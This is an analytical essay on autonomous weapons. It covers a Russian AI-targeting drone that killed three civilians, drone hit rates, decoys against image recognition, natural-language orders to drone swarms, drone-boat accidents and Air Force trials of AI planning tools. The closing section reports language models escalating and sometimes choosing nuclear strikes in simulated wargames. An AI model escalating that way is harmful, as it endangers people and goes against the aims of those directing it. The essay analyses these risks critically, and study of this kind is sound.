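The head of the regional administration said in UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since that morning. In the evening, a Molniya drone flew towards a station that its operators had picked before launch. Its onboard software was meant to choose the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

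An early local report, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), listed two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and said the drone had hit the station's grounds. If that location is correct, the drone came closer to its target than later accounts suggest.

Most of what outsiders know about the drone's software comes from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises these sources' reasons for thinking that no person chose the aim point. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none sent radio signals. Investigators found unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers in the wrecks, so they could view the terrain images the drones used to stay on course and the code that specified what they were trained to attack.

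A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the drone could have been following a programmed route. The minicomputer doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target either, since it could have been there only to compare the ground with the terrain images. The strongest evidence is the list of target types in the code, but the public has only the word of experts from one side in the war for it. The reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, which had not exploded, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

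The Ukrainian account is still probably right. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its product. Before the attack, Beskrestnov had also described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer in UNIAN's *Плохой знак*, so officials did not come up with this explanation after the deaths.

Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports that this holds if the findings are confirmed, a condition some other outlets leave out. Bondar's think tank had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in its report on Russia, but "casualties" can include the wounded, so the two statements may be compatible.

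### A place and a list of object types

The collision with the building was a navigation failure, which makes it a case of platform fallibility. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. It is not known whether the software had picked out a tank before the collision, so the deaths don't show how well it recognises tanks. Pilots also crash drones, but one with a working video link might have seen the wall or the people in time.

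The instruction, a place and a list of object types, raises separate problems that would have remained even if the drone had flown perfectly. The colonel's order to stop the fuel lorries was incomplete, but it at least stated a result she wanted, which a list of types doesn't. The list also doesn't specify what to do if people are standing beside the tank, if the tank is out of sight or if a building is in the way, or whether a similar tank behind the bakery next door counts. Even very capable software couldn't work these things out from the list, because it doesn't include the purpose of the strike. Richer forms of order, such as instructions in ordinary language, could include more of this information.

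How much a list permits also depends on how accurately the drone's position is known. Software that looks for tanks within 100 metres of the intended point searches about 3 hectares. If uncertainty about the drone's position forces it to search within 300 metres, the area grows to about 28 hectares. In an evenly built-up district, about nine times as many objects would then match the same list.

The widest target list on record comes from Ukraine. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), drawing on New Scientist, reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters once flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Software can hardly misread such an order, but the order did not exclude civilians, so any protection they had came from the people who chose the place and time. The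 same instruction would have been indefensible in a city.

An incident from May 2025 is a better candidate for misreading. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones choosing their own target. The software misread its instructions if the planners wanted only the original target attacked, but followed them if the planners had listed vehicles as targets wherever the drones found them. An investigator would need the mission file to tell which happened, because the flight path alone doesn't show what the planners wanted.

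The order at Zaporizhzhia also raises a legal question, because a petrol station is normally a civilian object. Attacking one can be lawful only if the station contributes effectively to military action, for example by fuelling army lorries, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive in relation to that advantage. Nobody can judge these conditions from a list of object types, so somebody has to assess the particular station before launch.

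Three days after the attacks on 6 July, a drone hit another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). Local services told reporters that the targets of such drones included fuel dispensers and propane tanks as well as military sites. The repeated attacks suggest that the stations were hit because they were petrol stations, though Russian planners may have had information that these particular ones supplied the army.

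If the order was unlawful, better software would not have made the attack acceptable. A drone that flew around the building and hit a propane tank at a working petrol station might have killed more people than this one did. People had put propane tanks on the list, and the software only had to find one. It did not have to interpret the laws of war, a task that analysts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) fear such weapons leave to machines. Experts in Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* make the related point that autonomous systems can't fully tell soldiers from civilians. This drone was searching for objects and, as far as anyone has reported, did not attempt that distinction.

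### Hit rates from the field

The published success rates come from people with a stake in the technology. Bondar is a former adviser to Kyiv (Breaking Defense, 2025), and her figures come from soldiers who want better drones and companies that sell them. Ihor Matviyuk runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center.

| Who gave the figure | What it describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators, to CSIS | Missions with small, cheap drones flown by hand | 10–15% |
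| Front-line operators, to CSIS | Missions flown by hand by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Soldiers and companies, to CSIS | Strikes with automatic navigation | 70–80% |
| Matviyuk, to Military Times | Targets that automatic targeting captures | Under 50% |

CSIS compares the 70 to 80 per cent success rate with 10 to 20 per cent without such navigation, and concludes that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed. That is correct if the starting point is 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. Compared with highly skilled pilots, success is 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be that average pilots no longer need rare skills.

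Bondar also reports a fall from eight or nine drones per target to one or two, which fits these figures. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, which is 8 at 12.5 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both claims rest on the same round of interviews.

The study does not say how many launches the rate is based on. It relies on the agreement of several interviewees from different organisations, and it is unclear which flights they had in mind. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before a pilot can mark a target, and hits with 45 of the other 60. The success rate is 75 per cent of the drones that locked on to a target, but only 45 per cent of those launched. A hit also means landing within what operators call a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably strike the tank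 or trench, but not at a chosen point. A miss of a few metres matters much less in an empty field than beside an apartment building.

Matviyuk's figure describes an earlier step and is closer to recall than to a hit rate. Asked about software that finds targets by itself, he told Military Times that it captures "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged. His company leaves the decision to strike to an operator, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", so the weakness of full automation is a selling point for him. But he has little reason to belittle automatic targeting, since he also says that his company is working on more autonomy and that such targeting is effective in large offensives where targets are not camouflaged.

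A drone that chooses its own target has to find the target and then hit it. As an illustration, if the software finds 45 per cent of the targets and guidance hits 75 per cent of those, the drone destroys 34 per cent of them all. That is within the range for highly skilled pilots flying by hand, so an army might gain little by letting software choose where the radio link works. Where jamming has cut the link, a pilot who can't see the target will hit almost nothing, and 34 per cent would be a large improvement. Software with mediocre recall could therefore still be attractive to both armies.

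None of the published rates measures how often drones hit the wrong target. If a drone destroys a baker's van because its software mistook it for an army lorry, it has still completed its flight and hit what it aimed at, so a unit could record the strike as a success. To judge the danger to civilians, outsiders would need to know what share of the objects struck were intended targets, and whether anyone checked afterwards.

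### Camouflage, decoys and plastic sheeting

In its summary, CSIS credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but in a later chapter it lists inflatable tanks and false artillery positions among the things that confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims may be true at different times, as developers retrain their models on new footage and the enemy changes its tricks. Matviyuk's experience suggests that camouflage often works.

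Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. To gauge the risk of misuse, the company had language models write guidance code for a drone and counted how often it hit a vehicle that the test had already marked, so the code had to follow a target but not choose one. Code by Claude Opus 5, the best model, hit a parked, easily visible vehicle in 80 per cent of launches, a moving one in 47 per cent and one with low contrast in 8 per cent. It almost never succeeded against camouflage, evasion or decoys. Over all nine settings it hit in 20 per cent of 540 launches, but that average depends on how many hard settings the designers included, and it counts early attempts with unfinished code. Because the flights were simulated, the steep fall between settings is more informative than any single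 rate.

Defenders in Zaporizhzhia are trying to exploit this weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and that the city also has roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Netting can stop a drone whether a person or software picked its target, but the sheeting is useful mainly against software that must recognise the tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the Russian software had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. A propane tank behind crooked plastic may not resemble anything in that training, which would be a distribution shift the defenders created on purpose.

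No figures show how often the sheeting works, and hiding the tank may not save the people near it. A drone that finds no tank might crash, fly on or attack something else on its list, such as a fuel dispenser with a customer beside it. Its behavior depends on whether its programmers considered that case and what they decided.

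## Giving mission orders to drones in ordinary language

An order in ordinary language can include a deadline, an exception and the reason for the mission, which gives a drone much more information than the target lists on Russia's Molniya drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that turns spoken or written orders into tasks for a whole group of drones. Armies already give such orders to people, but they rely on the recipients to work out much that the orders don't state.

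### What a lieutenant adds to an order

Most Western armies say they follow mission command, a philosophy that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander says what the operation should achieve and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates decide how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, under which mission command is impossible without commander's intent. In that doctrine, the intent includes the method as well as the purpose and desired end.

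A statement of intent can be short because the commander and her subordinates already share so much. The doctrine makes her responsible for making sure everyone understands the problem, and obliges subordinates to use their initiative. A lieutenant has attended the briefing, knows when the rest of the brigade will move, has been trained in the laws of war and can radio a question.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that as robots become more autonomous, people should command them rather than control them in detail. They say that "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes that somebody micromanages the machine. But when they consider whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on the machine's role. For now, orders given to a machine therefore need to state more than orders given to a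 lieutenant. At a minimum, they must specify an area, a period of time, types of object, permitted actions, prohibitions and conditions for stopping.

### One order and its translations

Suppose the colonel tells six armed drones, "Stop vehicles leaving by the north road until 0600; do not fire if civilians are near." One program turns her speech into text. A language model turns the text into a structured task, with a value for each of the six items. Planning software divides the task among the drones, and programs on board each drone turn its share into flight commands and rules for using its weapon.

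The first translation can drop the word "not" or turn "north" into "fourth". Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes voice control as probably the hardest part of the Pentagon's project. A misheard word is easy to spot in a transcript, but the second translation can go wrong even when every word is transcribed correctly.

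| What the drones need | The colonel's words | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | "by the north road" | The last junction in the town | The whole road to the next town |
| Time | "until 0600" | 0600 local time | 0600 GMT |
| Object types | "vehicles" | Military vehicles | Anything on wheels, including ambulances |
| Permitted actions | "Stop" | Warn the driver first | Destroy the vehicle |
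| Prohibitions | "if civilians are near" | Anyone on foot within 50 metres | Any civilian within 200 metres, including in the vehicle |
| Stopping conditions | None except the time | Carry on until 0600 | Return if the radio link fails |

A soldier at a roadblock would signal to a driver before shooting. Drones that carry only explosives have few ways of stopping a lorry, and since the order mentions firing, a language model could reasonably interpret "stop" as "destroy". If a lorry driver sees the drones, brakes and turns back towards the town, the colonel has what she asked for, but a drone tasked with destroying vehicles on the north road would still attack.

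"Near" has to be defined as a specific distance. A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 0.8 hectares, while one with a radius of 200 metres covers 12.6 hectares, 16 times as much. The definition also has to specify when the distance is measured. If the munition takes 20 seconds to arrive, a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second can travel 100 metres between the decision to fire and the explosion. The definition must also specify which civilians count. A civilian driving a lorry is as near to it as possible, so on one reading the drones must never fire at a vehicle with a civilian in it. If only people on foot count, the drones may fire at a family in a car.

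In practice, a drone holds fire only if its camera software reports civilians. If that software detects 90 per cent of people, the drone will not hold fire for one lone pedestrian in ten. Missing the pedestrian is platform fallibility, whereas choosing 50 metres when the colonel meant 200 is misreading of instructions. A stricter rule would allow a drone to fire only when it has a clear view of the whole circle and sees nobody in it, but it would then hardly ever fire on a dark road lined with trees. Somebody has to choose between these rules, and the colonel may not realise that her order leaves the choice open.

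The order also leaves out its purpose. She may want to keep an enemy officer from escaping before a raid at 0600, in which case a man walking out across the fields matters more than a bread van on the road. Or she may want the road free for her own convoy at 0600, in which case six burning lorries would block it even though the drones had followed the order exactly. A lieutenant would understand which she meant if she added "so that our convoy can use the road at 0600", and a language model could probably use the clause too. But if the structured task has no field for the purpose, the clause will never reach the drones.

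### When the situation changes after launch

At 0300 the two sides agree to evacuate a hospital, and ambulances set off along the north road. The colonel can change the drones' order if the radio works. If it doesn't, the drones still have the order they received at launch, whereas a lieutenant at the roadside would see the ambulances and let them through.

According to Breaking Defense, the competition's rules require the software to work under "intermittent connectivity" and show operators a realistic picture of their communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". The software must also adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask a person for instructions. That is sensible where an enemy jams the radio, but the software may then have to reinterpret an order when nobody can correct it.

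In one sample command from the official guidance, craft are told to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The command doesn't define a threat or specify what the craft should do if one crosses. A human crew would know both from the rest of the briefing, so a system needs the briefing as well as the sentence to handle this command well.

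### Scout AI and the swarm competition

Scout AI (2026), a Californian start-up, first showed its Fury Orchestrator to the public on 18 February. In the company's film, Fury turns a commander's objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones, on real hardware and without a script. TechSpot reports that in a closed test in central California, apparently the one shown in the film, the system found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) planned the mission. It passed parts of the mission to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones, and these smaller models sent commands to the driving and flight software.

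Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in a structured text format, JSON, that the vehicle's existing software can accept. Fury submits its plan for approval before carrying it out. An order therefore passes through several translations, and the chance that its meaning changes grows with each one. If each of three steps preserved the meaning 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 94 per cent of orders would keep their meaning through all three.

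The demonstration shows that the chain can work, but one filmed success from the company selling the product is not enough to estimate how often commands are misread. A single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

The Pentagon's competition could produce better evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for software that takes voice, text and touch input and works with any vehicle. Companies go through increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail to complete one. The announcement sets no limit on how many commands an entry may misread. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* later reported that evaluators were testing the entries live and considering whether they reduced the operator's workload and could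 integrate different unmanned systems. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

At least two of the successful submissions included technology from OpenAI. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, that the technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. OpenAI called its involvement cursory and said that two partners had chosen to use its open-source model. This limits what the model may decide, but it could still cause a wrong attack by mistranslating a command. For example, if it wrongly turns "near" into 50 metres, the software that controls the weapons will apply that distance.

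It can also be unclear how much a swarm has interpreted its orders. In a video of another Pentagon experiment, held on 8 January, a narrator said that a leader drone would identify targets for three others. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and that the drones only had to work out how to attack them.

A civilian contest in Germany suggests how to measure drones' misreading of instructions. Lupa.cz's *Český dron, který poslouchá na slovo, uspěl v Německu* describes finals in which drones flew without GPS or a pilot and were given only an instruction in everyday language. In one task, a customer said he couldn't come to the door but would wave from a window of house number 14, and the drone had to leave the parcel at the entrance directly below him. In another, it had to take a medical kit to an injured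 person in a red T-shirt who lay partly hidden behind a building. The Czech team that did best on the second task uses software that maps the objects the drone detects, then searches the map for whatever matches the instruction.

These tasks have a known right answer, so a referee can count mistakes. A military version could use several hundred orders, each worded in several ways, with the intended result written down beforehand. If a drone went to the wrong house, the referees would need to record whether it misunderstood "number 14" or misread the digits on the wall. The test should also include orders that nobody can carry out safely without more information, to see whether the software asks for it.

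### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

A drone can fail by rejecting an operator's input as well as by misinterpreting it. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, and crews towed them ashore through the night, finishing at nine in the morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes these details from a Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which also cites the Journal, puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen, so 30 may be the number in the launch rather than the number that failed.

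Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. They also complained that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company replied that a software fault had forced crews to tow in several boats, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. The company added that trials which combine systems built on different assumptions are the right place for such problems to appear.

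The sailors and the manufacturer both point to the software, so this was most likely a software fault. The boats didn't act on their inputs at all, so they didn't act on a misinterpreted order. The accounts don't specify what those inputs were, so they could have been wrong. Going idle is a reasonable response to an input that makes no sense, but here it left boats adrift where they could endanger other vessels.

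The second case is harder to classify. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command.

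Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a passage from Manson's book on Project Maven about a drone boat accident. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object. But it was still tied to its towboat, so it pulled away, slowed, sped up and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. For reasons that remain unclear, the drone boat then headed at speed for the capsized towboat, and another captain put his own boat in the way.

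The accident began with a wrong command, which the boat carried out. But much of the harm came from the 80-metre rule, because whoever wrote it hadn't provided for a boat on a tow rope. As in the case of the colonel's bridge, the machine followed an instruction in a situation its author didn't have in mind. There may also have been a software fault. Disabling a lock permits autonomous mode but shouldn't by itself switch it on, and a boat following a rule to keep its distance shouldn't charge at a capsized vessel. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and a July collision between two drone boats both stemmed from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software.

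L3Harris, which made the autonomy software on the boat that capsized the vessel towing it, said the operator who caused the problem didn't work for the company and that its software had shown it could control a mix of vehicles. It also told Reuters that it stood behind the product's safety. BlackSea, which built the boat, declined to comment. According to two people cited by Reuters, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million.

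### Forms, read-backs, limits and advance directives

A structured order format has a field for each item the drones need. It catches omissions, because software can refuse to launch until somebody has entered a distance for "near". This fails if the language model fills the empty field with a plausible guess, so the format should mark which values came from the colonel and which from the software. The format won't catch a wrong value if it is of the kind the field accepts. It also wouldn't have stopped the message that unlocked the drone boat, if that message was in the proper format.

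Reading the order back for approval can catch such mistakes, provided that the software presents its interpretation rather than repeating the colonel's words. If it read back "Do not fire if civilians are near", she would learn only that it had recorded her words correctly. If it read back "Destroy any vehicle passing the last junction, including ambulances, unless someone on foot is within 50 metres", she would probably object both to targeting ambulances and to making an exception only for people on foot within 50 metres. Similarly, a prompt that explained what unlocking the boat would do might have made the operator on the dock stop. But a read-back can't reveal a case that she overlooked and the software didn't account for, such as her own convoy. It also covers only the plan at launch, and Fury adjusts its plan during the mission.

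An acknowledgement is weaker evidence of understanding than a read-back. In a fictional scenario in Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, a watch officer gives an authorisation code, and an undersea drone acknowledges the order, arms its warhead and detonates against its target. The code could stop an impostor, and the acknowledgement confirms that the message arrived, but neither shows that the drone understood the order.

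How many mistakes a read-back catches depends on the person approving it. If software misreads 50 orders in 1,000 and careful officers catch four in five of the mistakes, 10 mistakes get through. If the officers are tired, have approved hundreds of correct plans in a row and catch only one in five, 40 get through.

Hard limits on area and time don't depend on anyone's attention during the mission. A separate program blocks the weapon outside a marked zone or after a set time, such as 0600, regardless of the language model's output. It can catch large errors from any source, including a navigation failure, as long as the drone's record of its own position is still correct. Somebody has to enter the limits separately, because if the same language model sets them, a misheard road will move the target area and the permitted zone together. The limits don't catch errors inside the zone. A strip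 2 kilometres long and 100 metres wide covers 20 hectares, and the limits would not prevent a strike on an ambulance within it.

The capsizing shows that hard limits can fail or add danger. The lock was a hard limit, and a stray message removed it. The Navy's programme later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The 80-metre rule was another limit, and it made the boat more dangerous under tow. Engineers therefore have to test both whether a machine usually complies with a limit and what it does when it can't.

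In an earlier chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives". She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients set out what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Before deployment, commanders would work with the system in exercises and simulations, slowing down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that take too long. They would then have time to consult experts before authorising the system's future actions in writing, and would remain accountable for those actions.

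Such a directive could have covered the ambulances at 0300. It could also include instructions for a radio failure, a surrender or a late convoy. But it covers only the changes its writers foresee. Ten circumstances that may or may not arise already give 1,024 combinations, so the writers would need a default for the cases they haven't rehearsed. For the north road, the obvious default is "Hold fire and return." It would protect civilians in many unforeseen situations, but an enemy who learned of it could get the drones to leave the road by staging something unusual.

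Writing a directive a month in advance does not make a word like "near" any clearer. The rehearsals might help more than the document, because a commander who watches simulated drones fire at a car with a family inside will learn what her order permits. In her chapter, Devitt sets out a method but leaves the specific limits to those planning each deployment. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

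## Language models as planners and advisers in command exercises

Officers in a headquarters can read a machine's plan before anyone acts on it, whereas a drone that misreads its order carries out the wrong one. Planning software takes an order, a situation report and a list of constraints, and returns alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. Officers judge the options and a commander picks one, so the software is a decision-support system. Maven's language models already help with such work.

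*The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) quotes Major Jeffrey Wilson, an operations analyst with the US Army's V Corps, on the corps's use of AI in a large exercise. Wilson said the tools need inputs, instructions and definitions that reflect how the unit actually works. Without these, he said, the tools "risk producing outputs that are inconsistent or not actionable".

### How a fluent plan goes wrong

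Suppose the colonel asks a language model for a plan to stop the fuel lorries. Her briefing pack forecasts low cloud until morning and lists one refuelling aircraft, and this time it also includes her brigade's need for the bridge at noon. The model returns a tidy plan with timings, call signs and a paragraph on risk. But the plan arms the strike aircraft with a heat-seeking missile that can't track targets through cloud, and it has them refuel from a second refuelling aircraft that doesn't exist.

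The second refuelling aircraft is an invented fact, often called a hallucination. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If plans in its training data often mention two refuelling aircraft, it may write that here too, and nothing in that process checks the answer against the colonel's list. The mistake with the missile is an omission. The forecast and the missile's description may be ten pages apart in the pack, and the model has to connect them without being told to. Neither mistake makes the plan read any worse, so readers can't judge whether the plan would work by how well it is written.

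Both mistakes are platform fallibility, because the task was clear and the pack contained the facts. The model would instead be misreading its instructions if it treated the brigade's need for the bridge as a preference and bombed the bridge as the surest way to stop the lorries.

Developers can catch invented equipment fairly easily with a separate program that compares every aircraft and airfield in the plan with the official list. Omissions are harder to catch, because somebody has to think of each combination of weapon and weather that fails. Such checks may miss a misread purpose, because the plan can still contain only real equipment and suitable missiles.

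### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas. Software teams built planning tools, and battle managers tried them in a simulated conflict. Battle managers are the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first round, in which American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the AI's errors were on par with human error. Some of the gain could be due to practice, since everyone used AI on the second run.

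The second round, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) again reported that the software was as accurate as people. In September, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team behind the experiments, said that the software had generated ten options in about eight seconds, while staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But he added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

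His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. This error is an omission rather than an invented fact, as "hallucinations" in the headline would suggest. If the developers never gave the tool a weather report, the input was partly to blame. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. The general blamed the errors on the schedule, which gave developers two weeks to build the tools and left no time for checks and balances.

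His remarks don't necessarily contradict the official claim, because people's plans can also be unworkable. The number of options is a separate problem. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each would need over 33 hours to get through one company's output. Officers would look only at the options the software ranked highest, so the quality of those options is what matters. The official account mentions one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and says that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, although the higher figure is only a projection.

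The software did best in the third round, in September. Teams had to produce complete courses of action, for example to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent. The organisers monitored the output for hallucinations and saw none.

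### How the Air Force scored the plans

The gap between 48 and 97 per cent is large, but it compares typical human performance with the best tool. Seven teams took part, and Henley gives a score only for the winner. The best of several scores tends to overstate the winner's true rate, even if all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85 per cent and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent. Luck of this size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer should expect less than 97 per cent from a typical tool, and perhaps from the winner next time.

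The conditions also put the people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and given them an hour for problems well beyond air operations (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained them all.

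The company with the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts for its software. The reported time of under a minute probably excludes this preparation and so understates the work involved. In a war, somebody would have to repeat at least part of the preparation whenever the briefing changed.

The simulation also couldn't fully model weather, so staff manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The third round therefore provides little evidence that developers had fixed the sort of mistake in the general's example of using an infrared weapon in cloud.

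Breaking Defense says that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither its article nor Henley's reports who the evaluators were, what criteria they used, how many plans they scored or whether they knew which plans came from software. Evaluators who know the source may score a machine's plan too generously or too harshly. In its call for bids on the procurement site BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it wanted to learn how many opportunities to decide the human-machine team recognised or missed, how fast and accurate the team's decisions were, and how confident the operator was in them. These questions concern people and software working together, while the 97 per cent figure describes the software's recommendations.

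The score is also weak evidence of how well the software interprets instructions. "Viable and tactically valid" suggests that a plan would work, but a workable plan can serve the wrong purpose, as bombing the colonel's bridge would. The commander's intent was in the briefing, so the evaluators could have judged plans against it, which would make the third round a useful test of interpretation as well as competence. The two articles don't specify whether they did, or which tools used language models. Henley mentions language models as a particular source of hallucinations, but the winner could have relied mainly on conventional planning software.

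Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Later rounds and changing rules of engagement

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the first three rounds in one experiment. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and a third built the full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the tool's help. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Neither article reports what share of the plans was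 workable.

The operators also evaluated the tools, while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This arrangement is good for improving the tools, but it makes the evaluation a poor measure of them because the operators helped shape what they were judging. Linking the tools also creates a new risk. If the first tool mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the other two can produce an otherwise sound plan to attack it.

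Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that organisers changed the rules of engagement in July while the crews were at work. This comes closer to a test of reading instructions than the earlier rounds, because a new rule can make an acceptable plan wrong minutes later, and evaluators can check whether the software's plans reflect the change. Government software recorded how crews performed with and without the companies' tools, but the article does not report how many plans complied with the new rules.

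Testers would need to report both how many forbidden options remain and how many permitted ones the tool removes, because a single compliance rate would not show both. Suppose a new rule bans strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, and 40 of 200 options break it. A tool that deletes all 200 complies perfectly but leaves the commander with no options. A tool that deletes 36 of the 40 and keeps all the others handles 98 per cent of the options correctly but leaves four forbidden strikes on the list.

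Even this would test only a rule with a clear boundary, whereas many rules of engagement depend on words such as "hostile" or "necessary".

### Wargames with earlier models

Most academic studies have had language models lead countries, a much bigger role than staff planner. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games with eight fictional countries, all led by copies of the same model. Over 14 turns, each country chose among 27 types of action, from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one peaceful, one starting with an invasion and one starting with a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

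Scores for each action ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the course of the games. GPT-3.5's average score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, depending on the scenario.

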